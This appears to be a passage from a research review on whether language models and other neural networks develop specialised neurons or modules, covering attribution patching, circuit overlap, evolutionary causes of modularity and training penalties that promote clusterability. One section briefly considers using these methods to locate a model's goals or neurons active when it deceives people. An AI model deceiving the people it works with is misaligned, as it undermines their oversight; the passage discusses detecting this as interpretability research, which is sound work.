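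| N2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| N3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| N4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.50 |

N1 responds to the plural and affects the choice of verb, so it scores highly. N2 responds even more strongly but has almost no influence on the verb. N4's response to the plural makes the right answer less likely. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and selected the highest-scoring 0.1% of the model's neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model).

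N3 has the most influence on the verb, but the method gives it a score of zero because it behaves identically on both prompts. A neuron that recognises plus signs would probably score zero too, because it would be just as active for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. The method therefore finds only the neurons that distinguish one answer from the other, and these may be a small part of those the task requires.

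The formula also assumes that the gradient is constant between the two activations. The estimated effect of replacing N1's activation is a drop of 0.6 in the preference for "are", but if the gradient falls to zero once the activation is below 1.5, the true drop is only 0.2. Hanna and colleagues found that simple attribution patching was often inaccurate and used a version that takes gradients at several points between the two activations. However, such estimates are better for ranking parts of a network than for measuring their effects, and Han and colleagues needed only the ranking.

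Han and colleagues calculated the scores at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The scores therefore leave out what a neuron contributes at earlier tokens, even when attention carries that contribution to the end of the prompt.

### Overlap between 46 tasks

The study has 46 tasks in four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks:

- **Language** (8 tasks) covers grammar, word forms and categories, such as knowing that sapphires are gems.
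- **Formal reasoning** (20 tasks) covers arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short computer programs.
- **Physical reasoning** (9 tasks) includes whether an object floats or sinks.
- **Social reasoning** (9 tasks) covers emotions, beliefs, relationships and norms.

Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They included a task for a model only if that model got both prompts right in at least 60% of pairs. Guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

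The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both top sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If each set had 1,000 neurons, two tasks would share about 229 neurons within a domain and 58 across domains, while two random sets would share about one. The domains therefore use fairly distinct neurons, but tasks in different domains still share many more than they would by chance.

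The difference appeared in every model. Han and colleagues also ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps without giving it the domain labels. Its groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. The score is below 1 because the algorithm grouped some tasks with those of another domain. Han and colleagues set the number of groups to four, so the result is stronger evidence for how they assigned tasks to domains than for there being four domains.

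The important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers rather than in four separate regions, although language also had many in the early layers.

### Disrupting one task's neurons during another

Han and colleagues then tested whether the neurons for one task mattered to other tasks. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and ran the model on a second task, replacing those neurons' activations with their values from the second task's alternative prompts. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

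| Domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Loss in this domain from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The language and formal reasoning results come close to a double dissociation. The overall average mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points. Social reasoning had the weakest result. Disrupting its own neurons lowered its performance only about twice as much as disrupting those of other domains, and neither of its comparisons was statistically significant.

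The size of these losses depends heavily on the replacement values. Activations from the alternative prompt remove information and also push the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two other replacements. The table shows the losses on tasks in the same domain.

| Domain | Alternative prompt's value | Average value | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
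| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

When the model lost the most important neurons for one physical task, its accuracy on the other physical tasks fell by only two to four points. Accuracy in other domains fell even less, so the neurons were still selective. But the small losses within the physical domain mean that either other neurons do most of the computation, or they can take over when these neurons are lost.

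Han and colleagues separately zeroed a much larger set of neurons, the top 5% for a domain, and asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat changes a rubber band. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Zeroing the physical reasoning neurons instead left its sentences grammatical but its conclusions wrong. This is only one question, but the result for language neurons is very different from what AlKhamissi and colleagues saw when they removed language units.

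The word "language" probably means different things in the two studies. Comparing sentences with nonsense picks up anything a model does only with meaningful text. Most of Han and colleagues' language tasks compare two meaningful sentences, so neurons that the model needs for reading both score near zero, as N3 does.

### Similar prompts as an explanation

Tasks in the same domain also use similar wording. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, social tasks mention people and feelings, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a prompt template. The overlap might therefore reflect the subject of the prompts instead of the reasoning they require.

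As a check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It got both prompts right in 77% of the language pairs, but in only 3% of the formal pairs, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social. It did worse than guessing in those three domains because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. With the language tasks excluded, overlap within domains was only 1.6 times the overlap across them, and the difference was barely significant.

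This is good evidence that the prompts alone do not create the four domains, but weaker evidence that reasoning creates them. If GPT-2 is largely unaffected by the words that change between the prompts, attribution patching has little to measure. A more informative comparison would use a model that responds to the changed words but cannot infer what follows from them.

Han and colleagues also measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways. The best measure, which uses a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, recovered the domains with an index of 0.39, half the figure for neurons. They then estimated how much being in the same domain increased the overlap between two tasks after accounting for prompt similarity. The effect was significant with all four measures, but it was 0.14 with the sentence network and 0.38 to 0.47 with the three cruder measures.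 So similar meaning probably explains part of the pattern, and a better measure of meaning might explain more.

These measures also leave out the answers. For example, the answers to the arithmetic tasks are all numbers, so some of the neurons these tasks share might help the model produce numbers rather than calculate them.

### From specialised neurons to modules

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop a modular organisation like the brain's, and suggest that using separate neurons keeps computations from interfering with one another. Their results do show functional specialisation across a much wider range of tasks than earlier studies. But they compared small sets of important neurons and did not divide the network into modules. Even if none of the 46 sets overlapped, together they would contain only 4.6% of a model's neurons.

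Specialisation also weakens as the sets grow. The table shows the average overlap for four set sizes and the overlap that two random sets of each size would have.

| Neurons taken for each task | Same domain | Different domains | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

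At 5%, a task shares about 25% of its neurons with another task in its domain and about 19% with a task outside it. Han and colleagues note that larger sets overlap more by chance, but the last column suggests that chance explains only part of the increase. The most important neurons are quite specialised, and neurons become more general as their importance falls, so an analyst who studied only the most important ones would miss much of the computation.

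The choice of domains may also be a problem. Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested many of the tasks on people's brains. These domains fit the models much better than chance, but another set might fit better still. Human categories are convenient for an analyst, and Han and colleagues cite a mixture-of-experts model whose brain-like experts made it easier to interpret and steer. Such categories are less helpful if a model has abilities that match none of them.

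### Complete circuits

Hanna and colleagues looked for everything a model needs to perform a task. They treated the model as a graph of attention heads and MLPs and searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do the task by itself. To test a circuit, they gave every connection outside it the values from the alternative prompt and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on alternative prompt) / (full model's score − score on alternative prompt)

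If the full model scores 4, the alternative prompt gives −4 and the circuit scores 2.8, the faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%, which was the threshold for accepting a circuit.

They did this for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Half the tasks tested formal competence, which is getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The others tested functional competence, which is using language to do something, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. The distinction comes from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), which links formal competence to the brain's language network.

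Circuits for the formal tasks had a median overlap of only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. If the models had a language module, the formal circuits should have shared many more connections. Sharing may be greater within a narrower family of tasks, since *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports common units for several kinds of grammatical agreement.

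Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and a circuit for one functional task typically recovered 14% on another functional task. Between formal and functional tasks, the figure was 1% in one direction and 5% in the other. A clustering algorithm using these results put all the formal tasks in a group of their own. Circuits for the same kind of task therefore appear to share some important parts, but far too few for one circuit to perform another's task.

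Every circuit also included all of the model's MLPs. The connections common to all the circuits, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone", run through the full depth of the network. Leaving them out cut the size of each circuit by at least half. An analyst trying to understand a single circuit would also have to understand these shared connections.

These findings support modularity less than Han and colleagues' results do, although the models, tasks and measures all differ. Part of the reason may be that the studies compared different amounts of the network. When Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components instead of connections, they needed about a quarter of the model on average. Their circuits of individual units were closer to that size than to the small circuits of connections, so sets containing 0.1% of the neurons are probably far from complete mechanisms.

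### Finding modules without choosing the tasks

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) divided all the neurons in three Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) into modules without first deciding what the modules should do. They recorded activations on a varied collection of texts, then sorted the neurons and texts together so that each module paired a set of neurons with the texts that activated them most.

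The method tries to maximise the average activation of a module's neurons on that module's texts, multiplied by a balance score. The balance score is the harmonic mean of the modules' sizes, where a module's size is its number of neurons times its number of texts. With 100 neurons, 100 texts and two modules, the score is 2,500 if each module has 50 neurons and 50 texts, but about 2 if one module has 99 of each and the other has one of each. The algorithm starts from a rough division, moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest product, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

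The resulting modules corresponded to recognisable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues asked for 20 modules instead of 10, the writing module split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier given only the average activity of 15 modules identified a text's category 82% of the time.

Dividing the same neurons with k-means gave a classifier accuracy of 79%. Quite different boundaries can therefore carry nearly as much information about a text, so the classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that these particular boundaries are real. The method also puts every neuron in exactly one module and favours modules of similar size, whether or not the network is organised that way. Shuffling the activations would test the boundaries, and ablation would test the modules' supposed functions.

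### Goals, deception and stronger models

For Filan's purposes, the most serious limitation of this research is the choice of tasks. None of Han and colleagues' 46 tasks concerns a model's own goals or whether it is deceiving someone. The closest are the social reasoning tasks. In one, the model must judge whether Ali, who sees a candle inside a bakery, believes or doubts that the candle is there. A system would need to track beliefs in this way to deceive people, but also to explain something clearly, so finding the neurons for this skill would not reveal how the system intends to use it. Social reasoning is also the domain where the evidence for specialised neurons is weakest.

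Researchers could in principle use attribution patching to compare prompts on which a model deceives with similar prompts on which it is honest, but they would first need to know when the model is deceiving. The method also identifies neurons whose activity differs between the two prompts, so it could miss a goal that is equally active in both.

The six models Han and colleagues studied date from 2024 and early 2025 and are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. The method uses a model's activations and gradients, so outside researchers can apply it to a closed model only if the developer gives them access. It is hard to predict from the study what they would find, because specialisation showed no clear trend with size. Overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap across domains in the largest model, 4.8 and 5.9 times in the two models with 32 billion parameters, and 3.5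 times in the smallest.

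## Why training might produce modules

Testing existing models can't establish whether the next one will have specialised parts, particularly when specialisation shows no clear trend with size. To predict that, researchers need to know what in training causes modules. Most of the proposed causes come from biology, because organisms are modular. A person, for example, has a separate heart and liver rather than one organ that does both jobs.

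Biologists simulate evolution with programs that generate random networks, copy the ones that perform best on a task, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat this for many generations. The resulting networks are usually non-modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) attributes this to non-modular solutions being far more numerous than modular ones and usually performing better. Even if the first networks in a simulation are modular, their descendants soon gain connections between modules, because some such connection nearly always improves performance. In the forum post *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth asked what real evolution has that these simulations lack.

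### Goals that change but share parts

Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that a changing goal leads networks to evolve modules. They evolved small networks that took eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, where certain patterns on each side counted as objects. One goal was to report whether both sides contained an object, and the other was to report whether either side did. Both goals require the network to recognise left objects and right objects, and differ only in how to combine the two answers.

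Kashtan and Alon evolved small neural networks to recognize objects on the left and right sides of an image. One goal was to detect whether both sides contained an object, and the other was to detect whether at least one side did. Networks evolved under one fixed goal did not divide into clear modules. When the goal kept switching between the two, the networks developed a module for each side and a small final part that combined the answers. Only the final part had to change at each switch.

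This should make adaptation faster. If the part that has to change contains a tenth of the network's weights, evolution has a tenth as many weights to search. In a network without modules, a change that helps with the new goal is more likely to damage something else.

Observations of bacteria give the theory some support. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) found that bacteria from more variable habitats tended to have more modular metabolisms. But the theory requires changes that preserve sub-goals, and a variable habitat doesn't necessarily change that way. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) reports that in simulations the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates, and can fail to appear in some types of network.

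### The cost of connections

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested a cause of modularity that works even when the goal stays the same. An animal's neural connections take material, energy and time. If 20 neurons each connect to all 20 neurons in the next layer, there are 400 connections. If each layer has two groups of ten, and each group connects to only one group in the next layer, there are 200. When a task has two independent parts, the network doesn't need the other 200, so pressure to have fewer connections should remove them.

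Clune and colleagues used the eight-pixel task and fixed the goal at "both sides". In 50 simulations, only accuracy determined which networks reproduced. In 50 others, networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths also had an advantage, although this sum affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, they divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest *Q* and checked whether the left and right pixels fell into different groups. They also took networks with perfect accuracy and switched the goal once.

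| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right pixels in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfectly accurate networks at both low and high modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone would not favour modular ones. But the lowest-cost perfect networks were modular. Selection gave similar results when cost was the number of connections rather than their length, but not when a random number replaced cost.

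Some of the increase in *Q* probably has nothing to do with the task. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that needs information from all eight pixels at once, and a wiring cost still raised *Q*, though by less. Even randomly generated networks tended to be more modular when their wiring cost was low. The separation of left from right is better evidence that the task shapes the modules, because it matches the structure of the task and never appeared without the wiring cost.

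### The search for a selection theorem

In 2022, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, set out to explain modularity in both evolved and trained networks. Callum McDougall wrote the project's reports with Lucius Bushnaq and Avery, mentored by Wentworth, and collected them in *Selection Theorems* (2022). A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what kind of system a process such as evolution or gradient descent tends to produce. The team wanted one that would state exactly when modules arise.

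They began with *Q*, adjusted for the score of random networks, but did not trust it because it depends on the strength of connections. Strong connections can cancel each other out, as they do in the dog-and-night network. The team wanted to measure how much information the parts of a network exchange.

Measuring how much information two parts of a network share doesn't show whether they interact. Suppose one group of neurons counts the ducks in a photograph and another counts the shadows. Photographs with more ducks usually have more shadows, so the two groups' activations are related even if no signal passes between them. The team therefore proposed giving the first group activations that it would normally have on other photographs, and measuring how the second group responds. If the groups are separate, the second won't respond. The team had tried this measure only on a thought experiment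 about coin tosses, and they expected that applying it fully to a real network would take far too much computation.

The team proposed calling a change of goal modular if some network does well on the old goal, another does well on the new one, and the two differ only in the weights of one module. A commenter pointed out that this definition could include almost any change. A network often needs only about 10% of its weights for a task, so one could call those weights the module and replace them all. The team agreed that this was a problem.

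In their main experiment, the team tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's result for neural networks and mostly failed. The networks were non-modular whether or not the goal varied, and changing the mutation rate, the population size or the method of choosing parents didn't help. The replication was not exact, because the team simplified Kashtan and Alon's method of choosing parents. They also left out a second experiment from 2005 that used logic circuits.

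They suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might favour networks specialised for that switch, and a tangled network can be very good at it. This would preserve part of the theory, because modules would still be more useful for changes that the network has not encountered before. Clune and colleagues' adaptation results fit this explanation, since those networks faced a single, unfamiliar switch. The team proposed varying the goal at random so that no version appears twice. For example, a network could be given two handwritten digits and have to output *a* times one plus *b* times the other, with *a* and *b* changing during training.

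Another possibility was that their simulation could not find modular solutions. They had not ruled this out when they published a list of ten experiments for other people to run, explaining that they had several theories but only one person coding experiments.

One encouraging early result on the list was that modular solutions to the eight-pixel task seemed to be broader, meaning that small changes to the weights raised the loss less. Many researchers think that gradient descent tends to find broad solutions, so it could favour modules even without a changing goal or a wiring cost. But the team also reported Filan's warning that when his group repeated some of its clusterability experiments with another measure of modularity, it found no more modularity than chance would predict.

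### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues tested possible causes with gradient descent, which is closer to how developers train AI systems. They hypothesized that networks become clusterable because different parts compute different things independently. They used two versions of a task with two pictures side by side. In the "different" version, as in Hod and colleagues' test, the network adds the digits shown in the pictures, or the class numbers if the pictures show clothing, and gives the last digit of the sum. It can process each picture separately and combine the results at the end. In the "same" version, both pictures belong to the same class and the network identifies that class, so there is less reason to process them separately.

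The table shows the average n-cuts of perceptrons trained on each version.

| Task | Unpruned n-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs below all copies | Pruned n-cut | Shuffled copies | Runs below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, same | 10.04 | 10.10 | 2 of 5 | 8.92 | 9.04 | 3 of 5 |
| Digits, different | 9.87 | 10.31 | 5 of 5 | 8.46 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Clothing, same | 9.78 | 9.92 | 4 of 5 | 8.45 | 8.80 | 4 of 5 |
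| Clothing, different | 9.88 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 | 8.64 | 9.05 | 5 of 5 |

All 20 measurements for the "different" tasks passed the shuffling test, compared with 13 of 20 for the "same" tasks. Relative clusterability therefore rose as predicted. Absolute clusterability rose for digits but fell for clothing, so Filan and colleagues did not claim an overall increase. In pruned clothing networks, even the relative effect was small. The trained networks scored better than their shuffled copies by 0.41 in the "different" version and 0.35 in the "same" version.

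The two versions also differ in difficulty. Networks got about 99% of the "same" digits right but only 92% of the "different" ones. For clothing, the figures were about 94% and 72%. Harder tasks might make networks more clusterable for some other reason.

Convolutional networks tend to discard information about where something is in an image, so Filan and colleagues modified the test for them by putting the two pictures in separate input channels, like the colour channels of a photograph. Networks trained on the "different" version were again somewhat more clusterable, this time in both senses. But only four of their 20 measurements passed the shuffling test, all before pruning, and none of the 20 for the "same" version did.

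A task with shared steps had a larger effect. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons to calculate 512 polynomials in two numbers, *x* and *y*, at once. Each polynomial is a sum of terms such as *x*², *y* and *x*²*y*², and each of the eight non-constant terms appears in 256 of the polynomials, so an efficient network could calculate each term once and reuse it. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies.

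L1 regularisation, the standard penalty closest to a wiring cost, also had a different effect on this task. It made the pruned digit classifiers much less clusterable than their shuffled copies. On the polynomials, it lowered the n-cut to 6.67, compared with 8.47 for the copies, and all five networks passed. Penalising connections may therefore help mainly when the task has parts to separate. However, the penalty also made the networks much less accurate, raising their test loss from 0.02 to 0.19. These networks also have an unusual shape, with two inputs and 512 outputs, which could explain some of the difference from the digit classifiers.

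Another experiment contradicted the hypothesis. Filan and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of handwritten digits and pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate regions handled the two kinds of picture, the n-cut should have been lower for the mixture than for either kind alone. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines and 7.96 for the mixture. The mixture's n-cut was 8.26 when digits and lines had separate answer classes. Filan and colleagues doubted how far the result generalises, because the line pictures are artificial and networks trained on them with dropout did poorly on new examples.

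### Learning without any structure to learn

Gradient descent's weight updates alone do not produce clusters. Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks couldn't learn the labels, and their n-cuts before pruning stayed in the range for untrained networks, even after 1,000 passes through the data.

They then reduced the set to 3,000 random images. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the images, and after pruning all ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, with an average n-cut of 8.75 compared with 9.15. Only some of the networks trained with dropout memorised the images. Average accuracy with dropout was 21%, and six of the ten networks were more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues concluded that clusterability is a by-product of learning or memorising.

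Training a network to memorise random images with random labels, which have no sub-tasks, reduced the share of weight leaving a typical group by 3.4 percentage points relative to shuffled copies of the network. Training on real digits reduced it by 2.5 points. Separable tasks may increase clusterability, but a network can be clusterable without them, which makes clusterability harder to interpret.

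### Interference

Han and colleagues propose a cause based on what neurons do rather than how they connect. They argue that a network uses separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning because computations that share neurons can interfere with each other, both when the network runs and when it learns.

To predict the next word of a detective novel, a language model may need to infer who could have committed the crime, what each suspect wanted and whether a bullet could have passed through a window. It also has to follow the grammar. If the same neurons represent all of this at once, the signals can interfere with each other.

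During learning, a change that improves one skill can damage another. If *g*ₐ is the gradient of the loss on task A and *g*ᵦ is the gradient of the loss on task B, a small training step on A changes B's loss by about

−λ × (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ)

where the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose both tasks use the same two weights, and the gradients are (3, 1) for A and (−2, 4) for B. The product is −6 + 4 = −2, so training on A raises B's loss by 2λ. If each task had its own weights, the product would be zero and B would be unaffected.

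The product can also be positive, in which case training on one task improves the other. Interference should therefore separate tasks that conflict and leave similar tasks together. This fits the pattern of overlap that Han and colleagues found within and between domains.

Studies of gene networks support a similar idea. An organism's cells share the same genes but need different patterns of gene activity. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010) proposes that modules let evolution add a new pattern without disrupting the old ones, even if goals never vary. In the simulations in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (2018), modularity rose when networks had to produce a second pattern, and it rose more in sparser networks.

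The 2015 study of organisms that learn new skills found that modules can also protect what a network has already learned. But Salatiello lists it among the studies in which a bias towards short connections produced the modules, so it doesn't show that interference between old and new skills creates them.

Han and colleagues did not test their explanation directly. Researchers could do so by measuring how strongly the gradients of different tasks conflict early in training, then checking whether the tasks that conflict most end up with the most separate neurons.

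Even if interference between computations is why training produces modules, the computations don't need separate neurons. They can share neurons without interfering if they use different combinations of activity, as in Saha and colleagues' tanh network.

### Which causes apply to language models

Language models are trained without an explicit wiring cost. As Han and colleagues point out, nothing in the loss penalises a model for using more neurons, so the specialisation they found can't be a way of saving energy. Developers often use weight decay, which does penalise connections, but is a poor substitute for a wiring cost. The same signal can travel through one connection of weight 2, or through two connections of weight 1 from duplicate neurons. The squared weights add to 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so weight decay favours using more connections.

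Training a language model only partly resembles evolution under varying goals. Salatiello suggests that varying goals may explain why training on several tasks produces modules in image classifiers and recurrent networks. Language models are also trained on texts that require different combinations of the same skills. But each training step usually averages over many texts, so the overall goal hardly changes from one step to the next. A language model can also use the text to select the skills it needs, whereas Kashtan and Alon's networks had to evolve new connections each time the goal changed. In this respect a language model is more like an organism whose cells need different patterns of activity from the same genes.

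Interference is therefore the most plausible of these causes for language models, although the evidence is indirect. It might also explain why language models have specialised neurons but little clustering in their weights, as in Pythia-70m. Interference creates pressure to separate skills during training, but without a wiring cost there is little pressure to remove the connections between them. The two findings come from different models, so this explanation is only a guess.

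None of these causes gives much reason to expect a language model to keep its goals in a separate module. McDougall's team considered training an agent on many objectives that all require the same navigation skills, in the hope that it would develop a replaceable module for the current objective. Developers might then find that module and hold its weights fixed while the agent became more capable. The team called the idea vague and doubted it would work. Ordinary pretraining doesn't vary the objective, because the model always has to predict the next token.

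## Penalising connections between clusters during training

Ordinary training leaves too much weight on the connections between groups of neurons for anyone to study the groups separately. Filan's plan included a regulariser for this reason, and researchers have since tried several ways of making networks more modular during training. All of these methods improved some measure of structure, but few experiments tested whether people understood the resulting networks better.

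### A penalty on eigenvalues

The n-cut is awkward to penalise directly because it depends on which group each neuron belongs to, and a neuron can't move gradually from one group to another. Filan and colleagues penalised the small eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian instead. A network with a low n-cut must have small eigenvalues, but for the penalty to work, lowering the eigenvalues must also make the network easier to divide.

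The Cheeger inequalities provide this. Take the best division of a network into two groups, and let *h* be the weight that crosses it divided by the volume of the smaller group. If λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue, then

λ₂/2 ≤ *h* ≤ √(2λ₂)

If the eigenvalue is 0.02, for example, the network can be divided so that at most 20% of the smaller group's weight leaves it. In the original four-neuron network, λ₂ is 0.296, which puts *h* between 0.15 and 0.77. Its actual value is 0.3/1.9, or about 0.16. Because the upper limit is loose, a lower eigenvalue makes a good division more likely but doesn't determine exactly how good it is. A later theorem extends the result to more than two groups.

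Gradient descent also needs to know how each connection affects the eigenvalue. If the eigenvector assigns the numbers *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ to two neurons, strengthening the connection between them changes the eigenvalue λ at the rate

[(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² − λ(*x*ᵢ² + *x*ⱼ²)] / (sum of degree × *x*² over all neurons)

In the four-neuron network, this rate is about 0.94 for the connection from *a* to *d*, which links the groups, and −0.13 for the connection from *a* to *c*, which is inside one group. The penalty therefore weakens connections between groups and slightly strengthens those inside them. Nobody has to choose the groups, because the eigenvector changes with the weights.

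A network could also lower the penalty by rescaling its weights without changing what it computes. To prevent this, Filan and colleagues first scaled the weights and bias feeding into each hidden neuron so that their squares added up to 2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate.

Calculating the eigenvalues was slow, largely because of a coding problem that the researchers noticed only when the paper was ready to publish. They therefore used small perceptrons, with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and shrank the handwritten digits to 7 × 7 pixels. They trained ten networks with a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues and ten without.

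| Training | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Networks below all copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Regularised, unpruned | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Regularised, pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the regularised networks lost little accuracy and were more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms. The results for unpruned networks don't support the claim about relative clusterability. The unpruned regularised networks had an average n-cut 0.79 above that of their shuffled copies, while ordinary networks had about the same n-cut as their shuffled copies. The penalty probably made the weights more uneven, which made the shuffled copies easier to divide too.

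The pruned networks improved in both senses. However, their shuffled copies account for 1.12 of the 1.60 fall in n-cut, and about 46% of a typical group's weight still led outside it. The penalty also raised the share of misread digits from 6.6% to 10.4%, which is hard to call a small increase on such an easy task. The experiment didn't test whether the groups had different functions, so it shows that the score improved but not that the networks became easier to understand.

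### Clusters in the starting weights

Filan and colleagues also tried a cheaper method that changes only the starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and the weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About a tenth of the connections join neurons with the same tag, so the average size of the weights stays the same:

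0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1

The share of weight inside the tagged groups rises from 10% to 46%. Training then proceeds as usual. The table compares networks trained on full-size handwritten digits with and without this change.

| Network | Ordinary n-cut | n-cut with clustered start | Shuffled copies of the latter | Runs below all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, unpruned | 10.02 | 8.72 | 10.07 | 5 of 5 |
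| Perceptron, pruned | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, unpruned | 10.69 | 10.53 | 10.66 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, pruned | 10.46 | 10.15 | 10.00 | 0 of 5 |

The method did not reduce accuracy, and in pruned perceptrons it cut the share of weight leaving a typical group from 74% to 48%. It had little effect on convolutional networks. The largest networks Filan and colleagues tried it on were VGGs, and none of these scored below all their shuffled copies. The effect may have been small partly because they used a gentler setting for convolutional networks, which put only 28% of the starting weight inside the tagged groups.

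The perceptron result is also less informative than it looks. The researchers assigned the tags before training and made the starting weights between tags smaller, so the final clusters may largely be left over from those starting weights. Pruning probably strengthens this effect, because it is more likely to delete the smaller weights. The clusters would be useful to an analyst only if training also gave them different functions, which Filan and colleagues did not check.

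### Clusters fixed in advance

Golechha and colleagues did check, after using a penalty that needs no eigenvalues. They subtract their measure *C*, the share of squared weight inside clusters, from the ordinary loss:

loss = ordinary loss − λ × (sum of *C* over the chosen layers)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Someone has to define the clusters before *C* can be calculated. Golechha and colleagues first found them by tracking which weights changed together early in training, but the advantage of doing so disappeared by the end. They therefore cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, usually four. This works because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable before training, so the network can learn to put related computations in whichever block it likes. It also means that the boundaries reveal nothing about how the network would have organised itself.

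When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the already trained Pythia-70m model with the penalty, *C* rose from 0.60 to 0.98 for two clusters and from 0.12 to 0.95 for eight. These values overstate the separation because *C* squares the weights. If all weights inside clusters have one size and all weights between clusters have another, a *C* of 0.946 with eight equal clusters still leaves 39% of the unsquared weight between clusters.

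To find out what the clusters did, the researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They switched off all but one cluster to test whether it was sufficient to recognise a class, and switched off a single cluster to test whether it was necessary. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for trucks, and another for deer. A third was sufficient for ships and also helped with aeroplanes and birds.

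Hod and colleagues mostly failed to find this specialisation by class in ordinary networks. However, the network's accuracy was above 95% on every class, presumably on images it had trained on, since the much larger VGGs got only 86% to 91% of new images right. Some of the specialisation may therefore involve memorised images. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) describes the evidence on convolutional networks trained for clusterability less favourably, as showing smaller circuits for each class but clusters that were no more specialised.

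Golechha and colleagues measured circuit size by repeatedly removing connections that didn't help to recognise a given class. Circuits in the network trained without the penalty had 61.25% more parameters on average, so the penalty made circuits about 38% smaller. Smaller circuits should take less work to analyse, although a person may still not be able to follow them.

They also trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. It solved the task completely with a *C* of 1 in every component, so the clusters had no connections between them. Its internal representations of numbers resembled those other researchers had found in ordinary networks, which suggests it had learned the same algorithm. Separate clusters should make that algorithm easier to find, but the experiment couldn't show this because the researchers already knew what to look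 for.

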